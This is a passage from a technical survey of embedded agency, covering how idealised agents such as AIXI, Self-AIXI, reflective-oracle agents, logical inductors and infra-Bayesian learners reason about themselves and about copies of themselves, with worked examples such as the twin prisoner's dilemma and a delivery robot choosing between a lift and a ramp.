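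Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. A robot controlled by AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so a record of past misbehaviour doesn't teach it that it will misbehave again.

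An obvious fix is for the agent to predict the entire sequence of its actions and observations, using the same simplicity prior. Wyeth and Hutter studied this agent, which they call joint AIXI, in their 2025 paper on embeddedness failures. The original gap remains because the agent's actions are still uncomputable, so the full sequence is not among its hypotheses. Wyeth reports that the agent's predictions can fail to converge if it takes a sufficiently unfortunate series of actions, but nobody knows whether it would. Adjusting the prior gives a weak guarantee of convergence.

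An earlier attempt, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify.

### Players who learn about one another

Economists met the same problem in game theory. Suppose several people play a game repeatedly, each knowing their own payoffs and seeing every move. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to their current beliefs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

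Much of the proof follows from the convergence theorem. With a grain of truth, each player comes to predict the actual course of play almost perfectly. Each player's strategy is a best response to those predictions, so it is close to a best response to what the others actually do. Players may still have false beliefs about how others would react to moves that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in this setting these errors don't affect the result, because some true Nash equilibrium leads to almost the same course of play.

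It is hard to find a set of strategies that meets the grain of truth condition. Leike and colleagues give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let $\pi_t$ be the strategy of cooperating until round $t$, or until the other player defects, and defecting from then on. The strategy $\pi_\infty$ never defects first. If a player believes the opponent is using one of these strategies, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good. That response is also in the set, so two such players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

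Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. If we add it to the list of strategies, a player who thinks the opponent may be using it might do best to offer cooperation again after both have defected. No strategy on the longer list does that, so the players lose their grain of truth.

If player 1's best response is missing from the list of strategies that player 2 considers, a theorist can add it. But this changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps player 2's best response, which may now be missing from player 1's list. Adding that strategy may change player 1's best response again. The theorist therefore needs a fixed point, a list that already contains the best responses of players who use it.

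John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the condition is hard to meet for reasons that go beyond such examples. Leike and colleagues explain that in this and several other impossibility results, a set of strategies containing a grain of truth can't have certain desirable properties all at once. They observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, which can't be true of both players when two are learning about each other.

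### A class of worlds that contains its own learners

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle, and this provides the missing fixed point. Leike and colleagues choose one such oracle and build everything from machines that can consult it.

1. **The hypotheses.** A hypothesis is a coin-tossing Turing machine that reads the history so far and outputs the next observation and reward. The oracle's cut-offs fill in the missing probabilities for machines that might run forever.
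2. **The prior.** Each machine $T$ gets a positive weight, such as $2^{-K(T)}$, where $K(T)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $T$. Other priors also work, as long as a program can approach their weights from below.
3. **The prediction.** A machine with the oracle can compute the average of all these hypotheses. So the agent's own prediction is one of the hypotheses.
4. **The choice.** The agent asks the oracle which action has the higher expected reward, as the oracle agents do in one-shot games. So a machine with the oracle can also carry out the agent's best policy.

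Each agent's hypotheses therefore include computable worlds that contain several of these agents. The agents can be equally powerful and still learn to predict one another. If they know which repeated game they are playing, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies and they approach a Nash equilibrium.

A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues show this with repeated matching pennies. The first player, who wins when the coins match, repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads. The first player wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third, though either could win every round by changing strategy while the other's stayed the same.

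Both may nevertheless be perfect Bayesians. Suppose the second player starts out 99% sure that any departure from always playing heads will bring zero reward forever. Departing then has an expected reward of at most 0.01 per round, compared with about 0.33 for always playing heads. So the player never departs and never discovers that the belief is false. The first player can be stuck in the same way. Both predict the actual course of play correctly, and both have priors that include the truth. Leike and colleagues call priors like these dogmatic.

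Thompson sampling gets players out of this trap. An agent that uses it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before drawing again. It therefore tries a hypothesis with a probability of 1% about once in a hundred draws. Sooner or later the second player will draw a hypothesis in which departing from the routine is safe, act on it, and see that nothing terrible happens.

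Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent uses Thompson sampling over this class, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1. This holds in any computable environment with several agents, even if no agent knows the rules at the start. A program can approximate the policies because some reflective oracles are limit computable.

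The theorem compares each policy with the best the agent could do from its current position. If an agent tries something irreversible and loses all chance of future reward, anything it does from then on counts as a best response, because its actions no longer make any difference. So the guarantee does not mean that exploring is safe. It also has no time limit, so the agents may play badly for a very long time before they play well.

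In a 2025 paper on limit-computable grains of truth, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues rebuilt this solution using the stricter definition of a reflective oracle. They also proved convergence for players who know the repeated game, and extended the solution to agents that predict their own actions.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and a separate set about its own policy. AIXI plans all its future actions, but Self-AIXI plans only the next one. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

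Self-AIXI's record includes the actions it chose by improving one step on its predicted behavior, so its self-model learns to predict more choices of the same kind. A one-step improvement on a self that already looks one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" did not show that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers. Reflective oracles can fill that gap. Wyeth objects more strongly to another assumption, which he says "essentially assumes the conclusion". He illustrates the problem with an agent on an island that wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. Once in the water, it could swim or choose to sink. If staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0, then an agent that gives itself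 only a 40% chance of swimming values jumping in at 0.4. It therefore stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum.

Catt and colleagues' assumption rules out persistent doubts of this kind. Meulemans and colleagues show that the assumption fails for an agent that uses the universal simplicity prior. They do without the assumption by using agents that plan further ahead as time goes on. An agent that planned every step would plan to jump and then swim. But it would ignore the possibility that it will not act as planned, which is the mistake that sends the cleaning robot back into the radiation. Wyeth thinks there is an inherent trade-off between planning ahead and allowing for that possibility.

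Self-AIXI is still a dualistic agent, because its beliefs about itself and about its environment never affect each other. Wyeth and Meulemans and colleagues replace the two sets of hypotheses with one. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ is a universe, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for what it observes. When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, it updates on its own action just as it does on an observation:

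$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=\frac{w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}.$$

Here $w$ is the weight of a universe, and $\rho(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the agent assigned to that action, averaged over all universes.

Suppose an agent and another player are each about to cooperate or defect, and the agent considers four universes. Both players cooperate in the first and both defect in the second, and the agent gives each a weight of 0.4. It gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the other two, in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Before it acts, the agent gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating. That chance rises to 0.4/0.5, or 80%, if the agent conditions on cooperating itself, and falls to 20% if it conditions on defecting. Self-AIXI would stay at 50% in both cases.

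Meulemans and colleagues call the source of such links functional similarity. For instance, two AI systems may be copies of the same model, or two agents may have found the same solution to the same problem. They also argue that a simplicity prior favours universes with similar agents, because one description can serve for both agents. If each agent's program takes 100 bits, two different programs take 200 bits, while a pair of copies takes little more than 100. The copies are therefore far more probable than any particular pair of different agents. But there are about $2^{100}$ programs of that length, so the total probability of all the different pairs need not be small. The agent therefore has reason to take the possibility of a copy seriously, but not to be confident of it.

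### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against a copy of itself. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

To include imperfect copies, suppose that the other player matches the agent's action with probability $q$ and otherwise does the opposite. The expected payoffs are

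$$\text{cooperate: } 3q,\qquad \text{defect: } q+5(1-q)=5-4q.$$

Cooperating is better if $3q>5-4q$, or $q>5/7$ (about 71%). For an exact copy, $q$ is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. The agent with four universes has $q=0.8$, so cooperating yields 2.4 and defecting yields 1.8. If $q$ is 0.5, the other player's action is unrelated to the agent's, and defecting yields 3, compared with 1.5 for cooperating.

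This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. A causal decision theorist objects that the agent's choice has no effect on its copy, which decides separately. If the copy cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting instead of 3. If the copy defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting instead of 0. For any fixed probability $c$ that the copy cooperates, defecting therefore has an expected payoff $1+c$ higher. On this view, the payoff calculated for cooperating is high because cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, even though it does not cause the copy to do so.

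Meulemans and colleagues accept that the link between the two choices is informational, not causal. They reply that holding the other player's policy fixed while varying one's own is itself an assumption, which can be wrong when the policies are related. With an exact copy, one player can't get 5 while the other gets 0. They also give two practical reasons for using evidential reasoning. It allows ways of cooperating that causal reasoning excludes, and it fits present-day AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. These reasons explain why the theory is worth developing, but they would not persuade a causal decision theorist that cooperating is rational. Only the point about fixed policies addresses the objection, and a causal decision theorist can still answer that the copy's choice does not depend on this one, however well the two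 match.

### Learning that the other player is a copy

Agents don't have to start out knowing that they are copies of each other. Meulemans and colleagues analyse two identical agents who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. The payoffs are now 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating against an unrelated player, whatever that player does, but 1 point less against a copy. Each agent therefore cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that the other is a copy.

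Let $\alpha$ be the prior probability that the other player is a copy, and let $m_k$ be the probability that a strategy drawn from the agent's prior defects in each of the first $k$ rounds when the opponent does too. If the players are copies, only one strategy has to fit a run of $k$ mutual defections. If they are unrelated, two separately drawn strategies both have to fit it. The odds that the other player is a copy are therefore

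$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{m_k}.$$

For example, suppose always defecting has a weight of 4%, and half of the other strategies that are still defecting stop in each round. Then $m_k=0.04+0.96/2^k$. With $\alpha=5\%$, the probability of a copy is 49% after six rounds and 53% after seven. The agents defect seven times and then cooperate forever. With $\alpha=3\%$, the probability never reaches 44%, so they defect forever.

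Both courses of play are examples of what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about which universe it is in, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Agents who cooperate because each expects the other to match its choice meet both conditions, since their choices do always match. In repeated games where everyone sees every move, agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, provided that they avoid the zero-over-zero problem by giving every action a nonzero probability.

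A stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, requires all the agents to use the same method to work out what would follow from actions that nobody takes. The method comes from a shared probability distribution, provided by nature or a designer, over the ways the agents might be related. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The proof that learners approach an embedded equilibrium assumes that they all start with the same prior.

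The subjective version rules out very little outside simple repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, then for any set of deterministic policies there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, the dogmatic players of matching pennies each expect disaster if they ever do anything else, so they never test that belief.

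In this wider setting, even a dualistic agent can learn to cooperate with its twin. It comes to believe that its environment copies its actions, so that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. That belief is false, but no observation contradicts it. The case for the embedded agent is therefore that it cooperates for a better reason, and that a simplicity prior favors a universe with two identical agents over one with a special rule about copying.

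### How the constructions compare

Wyeth builds his agent, self-reflective AIXI, with a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle approach to embedded agents, but also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This predictor considers all computable universes, along with universes containing agents that consult the predictor itself. The description is circular because the predictor's forecasts depend on what those agents do, which depends on its forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists.

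In an online discussion of the paper, Wyeth said the two projects had independently arrived at the idea of predicting actions and observations jointly, with a grain of truth. He called the differences "pretty technical" and placed the inductor about halfway between his own construction and logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. A coauthor of the paper agreed that some of the results were similar and said the group had come to the subject from research on learning among several agents.

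Meulemans and colleagues regard the link between beliefs about oneself and beliefs about the world as what makes an embedded agent different. Wyeth argues that, with a reflective oracle, it makes "surprisingly little difference" whether an agent starts with joint or separate beliefs about itself and the world. Each kind of prior assigns every possible history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore learn that it is embedded, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that it isn't.

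That is true of predictions about what actually happens, but a fixed factor can still determine what an agent does. The two pairs of twins that start with $\alpha$ at 3% and at 5% have priors that differ by less than a factor of two, yet one pair defects forever while the other ends up cooperating. Agents that play a game only once have no time to learn.

Wyeth also tried to prove that his kind of agent acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep reasoning in the same way. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

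All of these agents remain unrealistic. They have unlimited computing power and rely on an oracle or a predictor that no program can compute exactly, which they must share to predict one another. Their guarantees apply only in the long run, and only to worlds in their class. Wyeth thinks that reflective oracles are a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others of similar or lower intelligence. But he doubts that any theory built on AIXI can directly address limited computation, because an agent with that much power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. He also acknowledges the risk of building a "theory of nothing", since every agent inside a computationally limited universe must itself be limited. He continues because some problems of embedded agents, such as radiation that corrupts a robot's decisions, seem to have little to do with how fast the agent can think.

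## Self-knowledge under limited computation

An agent can store its complete source code and still not know what the code will do. Suppose Emmy's program takes a camera image and outputs "left" or "right". She has both the program and the image, so she can work out the output without further observations. But running the program takes an hour, and she wants a good estimate within a minute.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output when its program is known. The input may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, and reasoning can't reveal how the coin landed. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which can be worked out by reasoning alone. The second kind is called logical uncertainty, and Emmy's uncertainty about her own output is of this kind.

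### Why Bayesian probability gives no guidance

The rules of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose Emmy's program outputs "left". That is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Emmy must therefore be at least as sure of "left" as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same holds for "right" if the program outputs "right". The rules require her to be certain of the correct answer, but they don't specify what she should believe before she has found it.

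Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because when a hypothesis describes a world that contains Emmy's program, she may have to run the program to find out what the hypothesis predicts.

The philosopher Ian Hacking and others proposed applying the rule about implications only to implications the agent has proved. Emmy could then be unsure of her output, but until she had a proof, any probability would be acceptable, even 99% for "left" with no reason behind it.

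The usual argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. By this standard, Emmy is irrational if she says "50%", because a bookmaker who had already run her program could always win money from her. Logical induction keeps this test but limits how much the bookmaker can compute.

### Probabilities as market prices

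A logical inductor is a sequence of probability assignments to mathematical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the probabilities as prices in a market. The sentences can be about numbers, programs or the prices themselves.

1. **Contracts.** A contract on a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day $n$ means that the inductor gives the sentence a probability of 75% that day.
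2. **Proofs.** A theorem-proving program publishes a finite, growing list of theorems. On day $n$, for example, it might list every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.
3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that decides each day how many contracts to buy or sell, given all the prices so far, including today's. The time it takes to write its order must be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. The amounts it trades must also change continuously with the prices.
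4. **Exploitation.** To value a trader's holdings, consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that basic logic and the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed level but can rise without limit.
5. **The criterion.** The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

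Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one contract a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has risked less than \$5 and gains 50 cents a day without risk from then on, so these prices fail the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten contracts on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents, for \$5 in total. Once "A or B" appears on the list, at least one must be true, so the contracts are worth at least \$10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market that pays only when someone proves a sentence. Prices in that market would be estimates of whether a sentence is provable, so a sentence and its negation could both have a price of zero. In a logical inductor, their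 prices approach a total of \$1.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

The prices and the traders' actions depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm handles this circularity in three stages.

The algorithm first gives the traders budgets. It goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding one more each day. For each trader and each whole number $b$, it makes a version of the trader whose trades are scaled down so that this version can never lose more than $b$ dollars.

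It then combines all these versions into a single large trader. The version of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, so the most the large trader can lose is

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{b}2^{-k-b}\,b=2\text{ dollars}.$$

If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, one of its budgeted versions could too, and so could the large trader.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the large trader can't gain. Let $V(\phi)$ be a candidate price for the sentence $\phi$, and let $T(\phi)$ be the number of contracts that the large trader would buy at the candidate prices, with a negative number for sales. The adjusted price is

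$$V'(\phi)=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi)+T(\phi))\big).$$

This adjustment raises the price of each contract the trader would buy and lowers the price of each contract it would sell, keeping every price between \$0 and \$1. Because trades change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only contracts that cost \$1 and sells only contracts that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.

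A computer can find fractions close enough to these prices that the large trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Its total gain then stays below \$1 forever, so neither it nor any trader on the list can exploit the market.

### A sentence about its own price

The sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 80 cents" has a new version each day. If today's price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and anyone who buys at that price gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells at that price keeps the full 90 cents. A logical inductor can't offer either profit forever.

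Traders in this market have to change their orders continuously as the price changes. If they could switch abruptly from buying below 80 cents to selling at 80 cents or above, no price would balance the market, just as the same kind of jump left the city with no correct traffic forecast. A trader might instead buy ten contracts at 79 cents or less, sell ten at 81 cents or more, and move steadily from one to the other in between, so it trades nothing at 80 cents. Over time the market has to resist traders that make this switch over narrower and narrower price ranges. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents or, in general, to the threshold $p$ in the sentence.

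The sentence is still either true or false each day, depending on whether its price is slightly below 80 cents. A buyer at about 80 cents gains 20 cents if it is true and loses 80 if it is false. Buying therefore breaks even if the sentence is true 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of days on which the sentence has been true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, and that no polynomial-time trader can find a bias to exploit.

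A reflective oracle answers questions about the liar machine at random. The logical inductor uses no randomness, since an ordinary program computes every price. The difference between the price and 80 cents only looks random to traders with too little computing power to predict it.

### What the inductor learns about itself

A logical inductor's knowledge of itself is mostly knowledge of patterns. Suppose Emmy's program always outputs "left", "right" or "stop". One can prove this for any particular input by running the program, but nobody can prove it for all inputs at once. If the inputs are easy to list, the inductor learns to give a probability near 100% to "the output on input $n$ is one of these three" by day $n$, even if the program wouldn't finish running on that input until long after day $n$.

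If no fast program can find a pattern, the inductor learns how often each outcome occurs. For example, it comes to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that the $n$th digit of π is a 7, provided the digits are hard to predict. Similarly, if Emmy's program turns left on 30% of inputs and no fast program can predict which ones, the inductor's probability for "left" will approach 30%.

The inductor also learns what its own probabilities are. Given a series of claims such as "today's probability for this sentence is between 60% and 70%," it learns to assign a probability near 100% when the actual figure is well inside the range and near zero when it is well outside. The margin it needs shrinks over time but never disappears. The paradoxical sentence's probability stays within that margin of 80%, so the inductor cannot determine whether it is above or below.

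The inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs. On average, its probability for a sentence today matches the probability it expects to give that sentence later. If it expects to be 90% sure of a sentence next week, it learns to be about 90% sure already. If it supposes that its future probability for a sentence will be above 95%, it gives the sentence at least about 95% on that supposition, even if it now finds the sentence unlikely.

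This trust has a necessary exception, illustrated by the sentence "My future probability for this sentence will be below 50%." If that future probability is exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives the sentence a probability near zero when it supposes exactly 50%. When it supposes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives the sentence a probability of about 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues prefer this limited trust to unconditional trust because it lets the inductor do better than its future self when its future self faces a paradox.

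### What the guarantees leave out

Most of these results describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit, and give little information about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is "hard to say" whether the inductor will be right about a given claim about its own beliefs on a given day. So Emmy can't rely on getting a good estimate of her next action within a minute.

She also has no way to calculate in advance how long she would have to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every figure below \$1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price always stays above that figure. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below \$1, so it would eventually be below one of these figures after the day calculated for it. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is provable by waiting until either a proof appeared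 or the price was too low, and no program can do this for all sentences.

The published algorithm is also extremely slow. It searches for prices by trying one list of fractions after another, and it tests each list against every way of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences that the large trader might trade. For 50 sentences, it has to test each list against $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, assignments. The inductor also cannot concentrate its computation on the question that matters to an agent's next decision.

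Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They defend the criterion by noting that they collected 17 properties earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about logic, designed the algorithm to have two of them, and found that ten more followed. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something general, although many of the ten are guaranteed only in the long run. No computable method could have all 17, because some of them conflict. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty.

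### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Even an agent with unlimited time to think could lack a true hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism requires less of a hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what will happen, rather than a single distribution, and is correct if the set contains the true one. The theory builds on older work on imprecise probabilities, where a closed, convex set of distributions is called a "credal set".

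A hypothesis of this kind can leave something undescribed by including every distribution that agrees with what it does describe. Kusum defines an "incomplete model" this way. After each possible history, the model sets lower and upper limits on the probability of some event in the next few observations. It includes every distribution within those limits, whatever that distribution implies about everything else.

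This matters for an embedded agent because the undescribed part can include the agent itself, its copies and anyone trying to predict it. A hypothesis that doesn't specify another agent's reasoning can be true even if the agent holding the hypothesis could never compute that reasoning. The alternative is to find a general and natural class of strategies that includes its own learner. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) say in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that this remains an open problem despite the progress with reflective oracles.

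The agent judges an action by its worst case. Let $h(x)$ be the set of distributions that hypothesis $h$ allows if the agent takes action $x$, and let $r$ be the reward. The value of the action, and the best value the agent can secure under $h$, are

$$v_h(x)=\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r],\qquad V_h=\max_x v_h(x).$$

### Taking the lift or the ramp

Suppose a delivery robot can use a lift or a ramp, and earns 1 point for each parcel that arrives on time. Other robots with the same program also use the lift, so the lift's reliability depends on what they do, which depends partly on what they expect this robot to do. Neither of the robot's two hypotheses describes the other robots' behavior or expectations.

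| | On time by lift | On time by ramp | Best value the robot can secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 60% to 90% | 50% | 0.6, by lift |
| Hypothesis B | 20% to 90% | 50% | 0.5, by ramp |

The chance for the lift can be different on every trip. A hypothesis that gives a range remains true as long as the chance stays within it, whereas one that gives a fixed 60% would be false if the chance ever changed.

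If the robot doesn't know which hypothesis is true, it can start by assuming the more optimistic one, A, and take the lift. Suppose B is true, and the lift delivers 15 of the first 50 parcels on time. If A were true, a result that bad would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, so the robot drops A and switches to the ramp.

Kosoy and Pathak measure the cost of learning by regret, which compares the robot's average total reward over $T$ rounds with what it could have secured if it had known the true hypothesis:

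$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

Here $h^*$ is the true hypothesis and $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. If the robot had known B, it could have averaged 25 deliveries in those 50 trips, so in this run it fell 10 short of that average. The ramp adds no further regret on average.

Suppose that B is true but the lift happens to work 80% of the time. The robot never finds evidence against A, so it keeps taking the lift and delivers more parcels on time than it could have guaranteed by knowing B. It does so without ever learning which hypothesis is true.

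The worst-case rule can also lead the robot to choose a worse action. A robot that knows B is true takes the ramp and delivers half of its parcels on time, even if the lift would have delivered 90%. And if a hypothesis describes nothing, every action has the same worst case, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. For example, the contrary builders can't falsify the hypothesis that the road will go east with some probability between 0 and 100%, but the surveyor can't use it to draw a map.

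### How quickly such an agent can learn

Researchers have derived regret bounds for repeated choices of this kind, which are called bandit problems. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the version with credal sets. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to more general decisions and improved the bounds for a class of bandit problems and for reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where actions can have lasting effects. The paper's upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. The paper does not address how much computation the learning takes.

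Kosoy and Pathak found a case where an efficient algorithm exists. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis fixes some features of the average outcome by linear equations and leaves the rest open. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret is at most

$$R_T\le\tilde O(\sqrt{T}),$$

where the $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the problem. Ignoring those, regret is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. No algorithm can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already have a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

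A simpler algorithm in the same paper shows how the learning works. It keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible and chooses the action with the best worst case under that estimate. It repeats the action for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the estimate, the algorithm enlarges the estimate to include it, which happens only about $\log n$ times. The blocks that lead to an enlargement add regret of order $n$, up to logarithmic factors. In the other blocks, noise in the averages adds about $1/\sqrt{n}$ per round, or $T/\sqrt{n}$ over $T$ rounds. Setting $n=T^{2/3}$ makes both contributions about $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 after a million rounds.

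The algorithm can work with an incomplete model of its world because it doesn't learn about possibilities that never occur. But Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations of their problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them if, as is widely believed, P ≠ NP. The result also doesn't cover a robot that can damage its own memory, because an action in a bandit problem has no lasting effect on what the agent can do later.

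The full theory goes beyond credal sets. Its basic objects combine a probability measure with an added offset, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. *FUNDAMENTALS OF INFRA-BAYESIANISM*, an introductory series of posts, uses this more general form for problems in which someone has predicted the agent's choice.

### Deliberately coarse self-models

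An agent can also save computation by leaving most of its own workings out of its self-model. Even in poker, where the regress of players modelling one another is finite, working through it exactly would take far more computation than any player has.

The forum post *World-models containing self-models* argues that computable agents can learn models of themselves along with the rest of the world. Its first example is a system that has no self-model and runs into a problem. The system learns which state and reward follow from each state and action, then plans by searching through sequences of actions. One action gives a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

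Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, and ordinary work earns 1 point a step. At the start, the system can instead press a button that earns 3 points but disables the system until the episode ends. The planner treats its future actions as free choices, so the system's model contains no link between pressing the button and being unable to work. The system values pressing the button at 3 + 9 = 12 points and working throughout at 10, so it presses the button in every episode and gets 3. AIXI's cleaning robot makes the same mistake when it keeps returning to the radiation.

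The post proposes a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone. This model implicitly covers the system's own behaviour, because the system's actions help determine the next state. To evaluate an action, the system uses the first model for one step and the second model for every step after that. If it has seen some episodes of each kind, it now values pressing the button at 3 + 0 = 3 points and working at about 10, so it avoids the button even though it has no information about its own source code.

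A commenter on the post objected that the second model ignores the agent. If some property of the agent's code affects the outcome, the agent can't discover this by reasoning about the code, and will learn it only when that part runs. The author replied that a learned model could include an approximate or exact model of the agent.

The commenter also pointed out that each hypothesis has far less computing time than the agent as a whole. Suppose an agent considers every hypothesis up to $l$ bits long and runs each for up to $t$ steps. The whole agent then needs about $2^l t$ steps, but a hypothesis that describes the agent has only $t$ steps in which to predict the result. With 20-bit hypotheses, the agent's calculation is about a million times as long as the hypothesis's.

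Both participants eventually agreed that self-modelling is mainly a case of logical uncertainty. Logical induction partly answers the problem of scale, because a trader can profit from a pattern in the market's prices without repeating the calculation that sets them. For example, it can trade on a price difference between a sentence and its double negation without interpreting the sentence. A short calculation can therefore correct a much longer one, though this too is a long-run result.

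Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes self-modelling agents for AI systems that operate in the real world with limited resources. These agents are meant to judge the value of additional computing resources, avoid being predictable to other agents, and keep their goals consistent with the definition their designers gave. Judging the value of more resources requires some kind of self-model, because an agent whose world-model leaves out its own computer cannot represent what a faster one would change. Hibbard also discusses how hard it is to prove that an AI system will behave ethically, and suggests estimating and minimizing the probability of failure.

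A coarse self-model can support a guarantee if it includes ranges for its probabilities. *FUNDAMENTALS OF INFRA-BAYESIANISM* describes how an agent can merge detailed states into broader ones, remain agnostic about the details, and still have a guarantee about its performance in the detailed world. For example, suppose a robot's self-model has only two states, "working" and "stuck". The chance of getting stuck in any hour depends on details the model omits, but is always between 1% and 5%. Then the chance that the robot is still working after ten hours is at least $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The robot can rely on this bound without knowing the omitted details, as long as the range is correct.

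### What each approach gives up

Suppose a robot needs to know whether its planning program will finish before noon. A logical inductor would give a probability that, in the long run, reflects every pattern a fast program could find in such cases. It is still meant to have detailed beliefs about everything, including its own beliefs, but there is no guarantee that its answer to this particular question will be good or arrive in time.

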